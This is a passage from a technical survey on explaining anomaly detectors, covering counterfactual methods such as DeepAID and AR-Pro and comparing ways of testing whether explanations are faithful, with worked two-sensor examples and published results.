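Idé and colleagues tried the method on an office building in India. A commercial black-box model predicted the building's electricity use from 12 variables describing the weather, the time and the day of the week. The building's managers wanted to understand past anomalies when planning improvements. Diagnosing anomalies was also among the top priorities of the ten professionals the researchers interviewed.

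One month of hourly data contained two obvious anomalies, on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The researchers computed one correction per day by averaging the first term of the objective over 24 hours. With ten nudges per feature, each round of the search takes about 2,900 queries, so the method relies on each query taking little compute.

Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the indicators for Saturday and Sunday. The building's electricity use resembled the weekend pattern the model had learned. The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. The researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar.

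LIME showed much the same weekly pattern all month. Scoring each variable by its distance from its own average picked up changes in the weather but did not explain the anomalies. The team left Shapley values and integrated gradients out of the comparison because it had neither training data nor an obvious reference.

The holidays are independent evidence that the explanation was useful, although there were only two episodes, both in one building. The correction changed the day of the week to one for which the model's prediction would have fitted, even though the recorded day was right. A person had to check a calendar to see why.

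### DeepAID and the number of changed features

An autoencoder has no separate observation to hold fixed, so a search has to work on the anomaly score itself. For tables of data scaled to run from 0 to 1, DeepAID aims to solve

$$\min_{z}\ \|z-x\|_2+\lambda\|z-x\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(z)<t,\quad z\in[0,1]^d .$$

The term $\|z-x\|_0$ counts the features that differ between the two inputs. Security analysts have to read the result, and a list of a hundred tiny changes would be of little use to them. But a count has no useful gradient, and minimising it exactly is impractical with many features. DeepAID approximates the solution in rounds:

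1. Start at the flagged input, optionally with a little random noise to make the explanation harder for an attacker to manipulate.
2. Use the detector's gradients to reduce

$$\max\bigl(0,\ s(z)-(t-\varepsilon)\bigr)+\lambda\|z-x\|_2 .$$

The first term becomes zero once the score is slightly below the threshold, so the search does not move further into the normal region than necessary. Writing $z$ as $\tfrac12(\tanh u+1)$ and searching over $u$ keeps every feature between 0 and 1.

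3. Multiply the gradient of this objective by the value of each feature. Keep the feature with the largest product and reset all the others to their values in the flagged input.
4. Repeat, for 20 rounds by default. To obtain an explanation with $K$ features, add up each feature's importance over the rounds, keep the top $K$ and reset the rest.

The final reset comes after the search, so it can push the score back over the threshold. Han and colleagues tested DeepAID on Kitsune, a set of autoencoders that detects network intrusions from about 100 traffic features. With $K=10$, about 91.5 per cent of the flagged inputs became normal. The other explanations were not counterfactuals, but a single query identifies them, and the operator can then allow more features.

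The second detector, DeepLog, is a recurrent network that predicts the next event in a system log and flags an event if its predicted probability is low. The alarm may come from the last event or from the events before it, so DeepAID determines which to change before it searches. If small changes to the earlier events would hardly affect the last event's probability, and the network gives some other event a probability above 0.3, DeepAID attributes the alarm to the last event and replaces it with the most probable one. Otherwise it keeps the last event and changes earlier ones. In one example, it replaced "failed to transfer block" at the end of a sequence with a routine message. In another, it changed the first event of the sequence to one that recorded the arrival of a block of data.

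DeepAID also helped to find a bug in Kitsune's code. Some of Kitsune's false alarms had enormous scores, and in their explanations certain statistics had values around $10^{28}$ where the accepted input had values of about 1 to 10. The researchers traced these statistics to an approximation in the code. Computing them exactly reduced the false alarms from 1,556 to 79 and the correctly detected attacks only from 66,597 to 66,476. Values that extreme would also have stood out in a plain list of the features, so the episode supports looking at individual alarms more than it supports this search.

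### What the comparison with LIME measured

Han and colleagues compared DeepAID with other explainers on 10,000 anomalies for Kitsune and 5,000 for DeepLog. They replaced the features each explanation selected and counted how often the detector stopped flagging the anomaly. With 10 per cent of the features, DeepAID outperformed the other methods by more than 50 per cent. DeepAID and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference back through a network's layers, were also at least 100 times faster than the rest.

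The other explainers did not work from the same detector:

| Method | What it explained |
|---|---|
| DeepAID | The detector's own score |
| LIME, LEMNA, DeepLIFT | A classifier trained to imitate the detector |
| COIN | Linear boundaries between the anomaly and normal data |
| CADE | Distances in a separately trained encoding |
| Nearest training record | The difference from that record |

LEMNA is a relative of LIME for recurrent networks in security, and CADE was designed to explain inputs that have drifted away from the training data. For LIME, LEMNA and DeepLIFT, the researchers trained a supervised classifier network on 5,000 normal inputs and 5,000 anomalies. Such a classifier can reproduce most of the detector's flags while relying on different features from the detector. If one statistic separates the sampled attacks from normal traffic, the classifier may use little else, while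 an autoencoder's score adds up errors across all the features. An explanation could therefore be perfectly faithful to the classifier but do badly when tested on Kitsune.

LIME also did not need the imitation, because it can fit its surrogate directly to a reconstruction error. The low results are therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that explainers designed for supervised models do not suit unsupervised ones. No other method in the comparison had access to Kitsune's score, and LIME might have come closer with it.

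The test also favours DeepAID because it counts how often replacing a few values brings the score below the threshold, which is what DeepAID optimises for. LIME ranks features but does not supply new values for them, and the test result depends on the replacement value as much as on the choice of feature. In the two-sensor detector with a threshold of 1, replacing sensor 1's reading with 0 removes the flag. Replacing sensor 2's reading with 3 also removes it, but replacing it with 0 does not.

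The speed advantage is easier to accept, since a few gradient steps take far less computation than thousands of queries or a new surrogate for every alarm. It depends on access to the detector's gradients, which Han and colleagues consider a reasonable requirement because the people who want explanations often own the detector.

### Two sensors and two equally short corrections

The Euclidean and city-block distances again disagree about the nearest normal input to (3, 1), and counting the changed sensors gives a third answer.

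| What the search minimises | Nearest input with score zero | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | (2, 2) | 1.41 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | Any $(c,c)$ with $c$ from 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Number of changed sensors | (1, 1) or (3, 3) | 1 |

If the search only has to get below a threshold of 1, it stops sooner, at about (2.71, 1.29) in the Euclidean case.

Only one sensor broke, so an explanation that changes one sensor at least has the right form. But nothing in the detector favors (1, 1) over (3, 3), and a program that returns one answer has to choose between them. DeepAID's choice depends on the gradient multiplied by the feature's value. At (3, 1), the score contributes (6, −2) to this product, which selects sensor 1 because it has the higher reading. If the gradient step has taken the candidate below the threshold, only the distance term still has a gradient, and the same rule selects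 sensor 2, so the size of the step can determine which sensor the engineer inspects.

Idé and Abe added the squared penalty to likelihood compensation to address a related problem. With the absolute penalty alone, a search tends to pick one of several correlated features at random. Adding the squared penalty breaks the tie in favor of (2, 2), which treats the sensors alike but describes one large fault as two small ones.

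The choice of units can also break the tie arbitrarily. In the earlier variant where sensor 1's units double its readings, the input was (7, 1) and normal data satisfied $x_1=2x_2$. Correcting sensor 1 alone takes a change of 5, while correcting sensor 2 alone takes 2.5. A search for the smallest change to a single sensor therefore selects sensor 2, even though it was working.

The argument for changing few features is much stronger with a third sensor. At (3, 1, 1), lowering sensor 1 to 1 brings the score to zero, while changing only sensor 2 or only sensor 3 cannot bring it below 2. The Euclidean search moves all three readings to 1.67, so only the sparse search identifies the faulty sensor.

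*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a method that selects features before it searches, then uses gradient descent to minimize the sum of two terms, one for removing the flag and one for the distance from the original. With two sensors, this search would succeed whichever sensor the method had selected, so success would not confirm that it selected the right one. An explainer that returned both (1, 1) and (3, 3) would give the engineer a more faithful account.

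### Counterfactual images

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) produce several counterfactuals for each anomalous image. In one of their examples, the normal data are red digits and the digit 1 in any colour. A green 7 is anomalous, and either of two small changes would make it normal: turning it into a green 1 or colouring it red.

A heatmap from FCDD, the image detector with a built-in explanation, highlighted the horizontal bar of the seven but did not show that the digit's colour mattered. A map of locations cannot easily convey that the whole digit is the wrong colour. However, FCDD's heatmap explains FCDD's own score, so the two explanations compared here were of different detectors.

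To make the counterfactuals, the researchers train a generator, a network that takes an image, a target anomaly score and the number of a "concept". A discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which trains the generator to produce realistic images. Another network predicts from each pair of images which concept the generator used, which trains the generator to make the concepts differ. Other terms in the training objective penalise changes that the generator cannot undo and images whose anomaly scores miss the target.

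Liznerski and colleagues check the results in three ways. First, they compare the detector's scores for the counterfactuals with its scores for normal test images, ideally getting an AUC near 0.5. Second, they measure realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images using a separate network's features. They divide the distance between the counterfactuals and normal images by the distance between the anomalies and normal images, so a ratio of 1 means the counterfactuals are as far from normal images as the anomalies are. Third, they retrain the detector with counterfactuals in place of its normal training images and test how well it finds real anomalies.

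| Detector and images | AUC, counterfactual against normal | FID ratio | Detection AUC, trained on counterfactuals | Detection AUC, trained on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, handwritten digits | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Classifier, traffic signs | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Hypersphere classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
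| Deep SVDD, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The hypersphere classifier and the ordinary classifier were both trained on unrelated images. For the hypersphere classifier on CIFAR-10, the counterfactuals all pass the first check, yet they are three times as far from normal images as the anomalies are, so the detector accepts pictures that do not resemble its normal class. Tritscher and colleagues found the same problem with adversarial examples. On handwritten digits, the counterfactuals are realistic, but the detector often still scores them as abnormal.

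Deep SVDD's counterfactuals were often near copies of the anomaly, which Liznerski and colleagues count as poor quality and attribute to the weak detector. But the copies may be faithful explanations, because a detector with an AUC of 0.55 barely distinguishes anomalies from normal images, so almost nothing has to change. Scoring the copies with the detector would show whether it accepts them or the generator failed.

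The researchers also used counterfactuals to study a detector with a known weakness. They trained a classifier to separate normal digits from blue anomalies only, and its AUC on anomalies of all colours was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the version trained with unrelated images. The counterfactuals for blue anomalies looked roughly normal, while those for other colours did not, which showed that the detector had learned to treat blue as the fault. The researchers left subtle defects, such as a scratch on a manufactured part, to future work.

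*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue et al., 2024) addresses that kind of anomaly by repairing only part of the image. It applies to detectors whose score is the sum of one term per feature, such as a squared residual, plus an optional extra term. Features whose terms exceed a threshold form the anomalous region. A diffusion model trained on normal data then fills in this region and keeps the rest close to the original. The same approach works for time series from industrial plants.

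They define four properties of a good repair. The total score should fall, the area outside the anomalous region should stay similar, the score inside the region should fall, and the score outside it should not rise by more than a set tolerance. The second property matters because, they note, an image with a very low score may look like static noise. Their method steers generation towards all four properties but does not guarantee any of them.

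The properties are easy to check, but they are weaker than the definition of a counterfactual. A repair can lower the score but leave it above the threshold, and no property requires the repaired region to stay close to the original. In the two-sensor detector, each squared residual at (3, 1) is 1, so with a threshold of 0.5 per feature, both sensors belong to the anomalous region. A repair to (10, 10) would then have all four properties, because the score falls to zero and nothing lies outside the region to preserve. The diffusion model would have to rule out such a repair.

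Ji and colleagues use the same four properties to guide the repairs and to compare them with those of an unguided diffusion model. As with DeepAID, a better result on such a test shows only that the optimisation worked. To judge whether the repair shows what the object should have looked like, the evaluator needs a picture of the intact object.

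## Testing an explanation against the detector

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires only the detector, not the knowledge of the real fault needed to test whether it is correct. The tests below start with those that make the fewest assumptions, because an explanation that fails one of them isn't worth testing further.

### Surrogate fit on fresh neighbours

The slopes from LIME describe the surrogate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) therefore advises checking how well the surrogate imitates the model near the explained input. To do this, draw a new batch of neighbours $z$ that played no part in the fit, with the same spread and closeness weights $\pi$, and compute

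$$R^2_{\text{fresh}}=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi(z)\,[s(z)-\hat s(z)]^2}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,[s(z)-\bar s]^2},$$

where $\hat s$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar s$ is the weighted average score of the new batch. As *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) points out, the loss that LIME minimises already measures unfaithfulness. But that loss is in squared units of the score, so an engineer can't compare it between an alarm that scores 2 and one that scores 2,000.

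Testing on fresh neighbours matters most when there are many features. Suppose LIME fits a linear model with 500 features to 5,000 equally weighted neighbours whose scores are pure noise. $R^2$ averages 0.10 on the neighbours used for the fit but about −0.11 on fresh ones, which is worse than predicting a constant.

A good result means the slopes predict the score within the neighbourhood, which may be too small to be useful. With neighbours spread by only 0.1 around (3, 1), the line for the two-sensor detector has an $R^2$ of 0.998, but it predicts an impossible score of −2 for the normal input (1, 1).

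### Agreement between runs

If an explainer samples its neighbours or background records, the next step is to run it again with new ones and compare the rankings. Without ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings of $d$ features is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. An engineer who will inspect only one sensor should also count how often the same feature comes first. If the top two of 100 features swap places, $\rho$ is still 0.99999.

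High agreement between repeated runs of an explanation method rules out little besides sampling noise. Gradients and residuals involve no sampling, so they are identical on every run even when the code that computes them is faulty. The same is true of LIME with a fixed random seed.

A stricter version compares the explanations of slightly different inputs. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, used

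$$\mu_S=\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

where lower values mean more stable explanations. They simulated a steel mill with 42 variables and found that limiting LIME to ten features made it much less stable. But an explainer that returned the same attribution for every input would get a perfect zero, while the exact gradient of the two-sensor score gets 2. A faithful explanation has to change where the detector's behaviour changes.

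### Replacing the top-ranked features

A deletion test checks whether the features an explanation ranks highest really hold the score up.

1. Rank the features once, from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top $k$ features with reference values and record the score of the result, $s(x^{(k)})$, for every $k$ from 0 to $d$.
3. Compute the area under the resulting curve,

$$A=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{s(x^{(k-1)})+s(x^{(k)})}{2}.$$

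4. Do the same for random rankings and for the reversed ranking.

A smaller deletion area means the score fell sooner. The insertion test starts from the reference and restores the top features first, so a larger area is better for a classifier's output. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Other measures record a single step. Sarpong and Commey list "comprehensiveness", the drop in score after removing the top features, and "sufficiency", the drop after keeping only those features.

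*Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes random and reversed rankings as controls. Without a random control, a large drop in the score is hard to interpret, because replacing almost any features may lower it. In the credit card test by Antwarg and colleagues, replacing random features lowered the score about 90 per cent as much as replacing those SHAP selected.

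*NLLog* (2026) presents a detector for computer logs and tests SHAP explanations of it. On one dataset, deleting the sentences that SHAP ranked highest lowered the anomaly probability by 0.547 on average. In the insertion test, however, the top-ranked sentence beat a random one by only 0.029, a small advantage, though its 95 per cent interval (0.013 to 0.046) excludes zero. The deletion figures exclude anomalies that the detector missed, because their probabilities started near zero, which makes relative drops unstable.

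The random control should also disturb the input about as much as removing the parts identified by the explanation does. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, checked this for six detectors of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They described each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, removed part of the graph, and used a diffusion model to regenerate the features that the detectors take as input. Removing the chains that led to outcomes lowered the detectors' AUC by 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the same number of random parts changed it by at most 1.5 points in either direction, even though the typical random removal changed the features more.

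The diffusion model was then trained to make the targeted removals look different from the original. One detector now lost 42 points after a random removal and none after the targeted one, because it was reacting to the size of the disturbance. These results describe each detector's behavior over a whole dataset and do not explain individual alarms.

The sign of the change matters too. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, define faithfulness for one input as

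$$F=\frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,\bigl|s(x)-s(x^{(-i)})\bigr|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|},$$

where $x^{(-i)}$ is the input with feature $i$ replaced. At (3, 1), replacing sensor 1 with zero lowers the two-sensor score by 1.5, and replacing sensor 2 raises it by 2.5. The absolute value treats both changes as importance. The exact Shapley values (3, −1) therefore get 0.5, while (0, 1), which gives sensor 2 all the credit for the alarm, gets 2.5.

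### How the replacement values affect the result

A deletion test needs a reference for the same reason a Shapley value does, and the choice of reference can reverse the result. The table gives the deletion areas for the two-sensor detector at (3, 1).

| Replacement values | Area, sensor 1 first | Area, sensor 2 first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.75 | 2.75 | Sensor 1 first |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | Sensor 1 first |
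| (2, 2) | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |
| (3, 3) | 1.5 | 0.5 | Sensor 2 first |

Suppose the true value is 3 and sensor 2 is broken, so an explanation that ranks sensor 2 first is correct. Replacing sensor 2's reading with zero produces (3, 0) and raises the score from 2 to 4.5. The explanation fails the test even though it ranks the right sensor first, because the replacement value is more abnormal than the faulty reading.

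The test can also be circular. For this detector, Shapley values computed from $(c,c)$ always give the better ranking when the test uses the same $(c,c)$, but values computed from $(1,1)$ fail when the test uses $(3,3)$.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in an image classifier. It compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the deletion test ranked them differently depending on the replacement values. A linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ shows why. Replacing feature $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, which favours gradient times input and integrated gradients. Adding random noise $\xi$ to the feature changes the output by $w_i\xi$, so the feature's value no longer matters and the test favours plain gradients.

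Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80 per cent of its score came from images unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues also found that the replacements that removed the most information produced the strangest images. This trade-off is worse for anomaly detection because the detector measures strangeness.

Instead of following a ranking, some tests replace random sets of features. Jakubowski and colleagues used the correlation

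$$\mu_F=\operatorname{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\ s(x)-s(x_{S\leftarrow r})\Bigr),$$

where $x_{S\leftarrow r}$ is the input with the features in $S$ replaced. Each test used 100 random sets of 20 features and took the replacement values from cluster centres. SHAP had the highest correlation for all eight detectors. LIME did reasonably well on the tree-based detectors but came last on the two autoencoders, behind counterfactuals.

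This test suits SHAP, which estimates the effects of such replacements. It suits counterfactuals least, because their attributions are changes in the features rather than shares of the score. Because every set has 20 features, adding 100 to every attribution would not change the correlation, even though it might make every negative contribution positive.

The way a test alters the features matters as well as the values it uses. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024), in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, added a classifier to an autoencoder for heartbeats and trained it on the reconstruction errors. They compared three explanations by adding noise to the readings each one considered important and measuring the average loss of accuracy. A larger loss counts as more faithful. These are the results for abnormal heartbeats:

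| Where the noise goes | Noise scaled to | SHAP | LIME | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to importance | The heartbeat itself | 0.409 | 0.401 | 0.375 |
| In proportion to importance | A typical abnormal heartbeat | 0.431 | 0.419 | 0.356 |
| In proportion to importance | A typical normal heartbeat | 0.338 | 0.314 | 0.277 |
| Top fifth of readings only | The heartbeat itself | 0.352 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
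| Top fifth of readings only | A typical abnormal heartbeat | 0.348 | 0.344 | 0.354 |
| Top fifth of readings only | A typical normal heartbeat | 0.293 | 0.268 | 0.269 |

Residuals rank last in the first three rows but narrowly first in two of the other three. Mozolewski and colleagues prefer noise proportional to importance because it separates the explanations most clearly, but a test can do that and still rank them wrongly.

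When a test alters the inputs but leaves the model unchanged, the inputs shift away from the training data, which Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call a major concern in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Retraining the model on the altered inputs reduces the shift but produces a new detector, which may rely on different features from the one that raised the alarm.

A more practical approach is to repeat the test with several references and check whether the test itself is reliable. *F-Fidelity* (2024) checks reliability by randomly corrupting an explanation by known amounts and seeing whether the faithfulness measure ranks the corrupted versions in the right order. This check requires a good explanation to start with, because corrupting a useless one may not make it worse.

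### Counting removed flags

An operator may care less about the size of the drop than about whether the alarm would have occurred. With threshold $t$, the corresponding measure is the smallest number of top-ranked features whose replacement removes the flag,

$$k^*=\min\{k:\ s(x^{(k)})\le t\}.$$

Over many alarms, one can instead fix $k$ and count how many flags disappear, which is the measure on which DeepAID beat LIME.

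A small $k^*$ shows that the detector's decision depends on the first $k^*$ features in the ranking, given the replacement values. At (3, 1), with zeros as replacements and a threshold of 1, ranking sensor 1 first gives $k^*=1$ and ranking sensor 2 first gives $k^*=2$. With a threshold of 0.3, both rankings give $k^*=2$, so the test doesn't distinguish them.

Alarms just above the threshold create the opposite problem. An input that scores 1.01 loses its flag after almost any change that lowers the score, so changing randomly chosen features often removes the flag too. Results are easier to interpret if the evaluator groups alarms by how far they exceed the threshold and reports the random control for each group.

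### Randomising the detector's weights

An explanation of a trained detector should depend on what the detector learned. To check this, replace the network's weights $\theta$ with random ones $\theta'$, explain the same input again and compute the rank correlation

$$\rho\bigl(\phi(x;\theta),\ \phi(x;\theta')\bigr).$$

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* averages the correlation between attributions for the trained and randomised models over many inputs. A correlation near 1 may mean that the explanation depends only on the input. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods produced the same attributions for both models.

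A low correlation is only a minimum requirement. Random numbers would pass this test, although they would fail the comparison between runs.

With reconstruction errors, a high correlation can also wrongly suggest that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose three sensors read (3, 1, 1) and the trained detector reconstructs each reading as 1.67, so the squared residuals are (1.78, 0.44, 0.44). If the randomised network outputs values close to zero, its squared residuals are about (9, 1, 1), which rank the sensors the same way and have a correlation of 1 with the trained detector's. Both residual maps are still exact, because each lists the terms of its own detector's score. The two detectors just happen to rank the sensors alike for this input. At (3, 3, 3) they would disagree, since the trained detector's residuals would be zero and the randomised one's would be large. It therefore helps to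 include normal inputs in the test and to check how much the scores changed.

The details of the calculation can also affect the result. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, cite studies in which randomisation tests were sensitive to how the evaluator normalised the attributions, the order in which the layers were randomised and the similarity measure. They warn that people can adjust such settings to get the result they want.

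### The sound of a wood planer

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a replacement test to a real industrial detector. The data are 7,562 ten-second recordings of a wood planer, or about 21 hours of audio. The training set contains 4,327 normal recordings, and the test set contains the other 3,235, including 4 of broken boards, 29 of stuck boards and 72 of boards that were too thick or uneven. The researchers convert each recording to a spectrogram, an image of how loud each frequency is over time.

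They trained the same network in two ways. The standard autoencoder reconstructs the whole spectrogram. Its skip connections carry detail from the encoder directly to the decoder, so it may reproduce an anomaly instead of correcting it. The masked autoencoder receives a spectrogram with random patches hidden, and its training loss counts only those patches:

$$L=\frac{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,(X_{ij}-\hat X_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}},$$

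where $M_{ij}$ is 1 for hidden points and 0 for the rest. The network therefore has to infer the missing sound from its surroundings. At test time it receives the full spectrogram, and the anomaly score is the mean squared error over all points, although training never penalised errors on visible ones.

The masked autoencoder worked best with 30 per cent of the spectrogram hidden in patches of 4 by 4 points, reaching an AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.916 for the standard autoencoder. With patches of 16 by 16, its AUC fell to 0.636. Over five training runs, the standard version averaged 0.885 and the masked one 0.864, with standard deviations of 0.032 and 0.048, so the difference in detection is smaller than either standard deviation. The 0.902 is also the reported test result, which suggests that the researchers chose the patch size on the test set.

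The six explanations are error maps, saliency maps, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradSHAP and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, GradSHAP approximates SHAP with gradients and random references, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the encoder's last convolutional layer.

Correctness was measured by marking the audible anomalies in 46 recordings and checking whether peaks in each explanation fell in the marked seconds. The masked autoencoder did better than the standard one with every explanation method, and their best F-scores were 0.63 and 0.55, respectively.

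To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted regions with the detector's own reconstruction and scored the result again:

$$FF=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s(X_1)-s(X_2)}{s(X_1)}\right).$$

Here $X_1$ is the original spectrogram, $X_2$ is the version with the replacements, and $s$ is the anomaly score, which the detector computes again for $X_2$. A value of 1 means the replacement removed the whole error. A value of 0 means the error stayed the same or rose, so the measure can't distinguish replacements that make the input more abnormal from those that have no effect.

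The masked autoencoder's explanations again scored higher for every method. The researchers rank its error map as the most reliable explanation based on both measures. Saliency maps and SmoothGrad located the anomalies well. Integrated gradients and GradSHAP were more faithful but less precise, and Grad-CAM was worst.

On the two-sensor detector at (3, 1), replacing either reading with its reconstruction lowers the anomaly score from 2 to 0.5, so the faithfulness score is $(2-0.5)/2=0.75$ for both sensors. The equal scores are correct because the two sensors are equally important to the detector. However, an explanation that highlights either sensor gets the same faithfulness score, whichever sensor broke.

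The algebra shows how strongly the test favours residual maps. For a linear autoencoder, dividing the earlier formula for the drop in the score by the score itself gives

$$FF_i=\frac{(1+B_{ii})\,(x_i-\hat x_i)^2}{s(x)},$$

where $B_{ii}$ is the weight of the feature's own value in its reconstruction. If these weights are equal, the feature with the largest squared residual always gets the highest value, and no other explanation can beat the residual map at choosing one feature. In the earlier variant where sensor 1's units double its readings, the broken sensor 1 gets 0.36 and the working sensor 2 gets 0.96.

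The two autoencoders are also hard to compare because each supplies its own replacement values. If the standard version copies an anomaly into its reconstruction, replacing the right region changes little and the explanation scores badly. The masked version's higher scores may therefore reflect better reconstructions rather than better explanations. The study also reports no results for randomly chosen regions. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced only segments that overlapped the human annotations, which mixes correctness into a measure of faithfulness.

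### Circuits with known answers

An evaluator who knows how a detector works can compare an explanation with the right answer instead of with the effects of replacements. Antwarg and colleagues did this with an autoencoder whose weights they set by hand. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues, *AI*, 2024) presents a larger benchmark based on four digital circuits with 5 to 14 inputs.

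The anomalies come from inverting one logic gate at a time, for instance changing NAND (which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1) to AND. A row of the circuit's truth table is anomalous if the change alters any output. An algorithm finds the inputs responsible by working backwards from the altered output. At each gate, it finds the smallest sets of incoming signals that change the gate's output when flipped, and follows those signals back until it reaches the circuit's inputs.

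In the smallest circuit, for example, one faulty version computes

$$z_2=i_3\ \text{NAND}\ i_4,\quad z_3=z_2\ \text{NAND}\ i_2,\quad z_4=i_5\ \text{AND}\ z_2,\quad o_2=z_4\ \text{NAND}\ z_3 .$$

If all the inputs are 0, the output $o_2$ is 1. Flipping $z_4$ changes $o_2$, but flipping $z_3$ does not. Flipping $i_5$ changes $z_4$, but flipping $z_2$ does not, so the answer is $i_5$.

The researchers compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and Sampling SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a different sampling scheme. In the table, the first number in each cell is the mean reciprocal rank of the first correct input, which is 1 if a correct input always comes first. The second is R-precision, the share of the explanation's top $R$ inputs that belong to the answer, where $R$ is the number of inputs in the answer.

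| Circuit | Inputs | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17 | 5 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.51 |
| 74182 | 9 | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| 74283 | 9 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.50 |
| 74181 | 14 | 0.86 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

Both SHAP methods usually ranked a correct input first but recovered only about two thirds of the full answer on the larger circuits. LIME did significantly worse. Adding inputs that had no effect on the circuit also badly degraded LIME's explanations but barely affected those from the SHAP methods.

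LIME may have done worse partly because of how the test was set up. The study describes LIME as drawing its neighbours from a normal distribution, which can produce values such as 0.4 that don't appear in a truth table. The researchers also chose the size of the background set by comparing results with the correct answers, which an engineer investigating a real alarm could not do.

The answers are not always exact, because the algorithm checks one gate at a time. When $i_2$ to $i_5$ are all 1 in the faulty circuit above, the output is 1 and the algorithm returns $i_3$ and $i_4$. Flipping either or both leaves the output at 1, because $z_2$ reaches the output by two routes and the effects cancel. Every change that alters the output involves flipping $i_2$, which the algorithm leaves out. The same omission occurs in 4 of this version's 20 anomalous rows, so a faithful explanation would score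 lower on them.

These results apply only partly to deep networks. The "autoencoder" in the study is a lookup table between the original and faulty truth tables, so it has no training error or gradients, and the benchmark cannot test model-internal methods. Every combination of inputs is a legitimate row of the table, so composite inputs never fall outside the data, which removes SHAP's main difficulty with a real detector. The benchmark shows that SHAP can recover logical dependencies under favourable conditions, and a method or set-up that fails even there needs attention.

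Knowing how the data were generated is not enough to determine the correct explanation of a trained network's output, because the network may have learned something other than that process. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, nevertheless classes comparisons with a known data-generating process as tests of fidelity, and comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility.

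An engineer can still check explanations of any detector against one known answer by adding an input that the software discards before scoring. A faithful explanation must assign that input zero importance, apart from sampling noise. Tan and colleagues use a less strict version, adding a feature at test time that correlates with the model's output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of an image. They count any importance assigned to it as an error. But if the pixel reaches the network, it may affect the output, and the explanation would then be right to assign it importance.

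## Comparing explanations with anomalies of known cause

Some anomaly datasets include annotations of the features at fault, such as the pixels of a scratch or the fields of a fraudulent record. A common score for an explanation is again the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen annotated feature has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unannotated one, with ties counting as half.

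Comparing an explanation with the known cause measures whether it is correct. This is evidence of faithfulness only if the detector relies on the annotated features, and a detector can work well without relying on all of them. Suppose auditors mark three of a record's ten fields as suspicious, but the detector reacts to only one of them. A perfectly faithful explanation gives that field the whole score and the other nine zero, so its AUC is 67 per cent. An explanation that divides the score among the three marked fields gets 100 per cent, although it misdescribes the detector.

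An explanation method can also score well against annotations because its reference happens to suit the faults in the collection. For the two-sensor detector, Shapley values with reference (0, 0) would score 100 per cent if the broken sensors all read too high, and zero if they all read too low. The squared residuals, which are always equal, would score 50 per cent in both cases.

### Fraud cases and wire mesh

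Few comparisons include both model-agnostic and model-internal methods. Tritscher and colleagues ran six explainers on two detectors and compared the results with annotations.

The first detector is an autoencoder trained on 32,337 normal accounting records. The data come from a business game played on real accounting software, in which some participants committed fraud. Auditing experts marked the suspicious fields in 86 fraud cases. The second detector looks for defects in photographs of wire mesh. It was trained on 264 normal images and tested on 57 defective ones. Its "teacher" is three layers of a pretrained image network, and its "student" is trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs on normal images. Their outputs differ where an image is unusual, and the average difference is the anomaly score.

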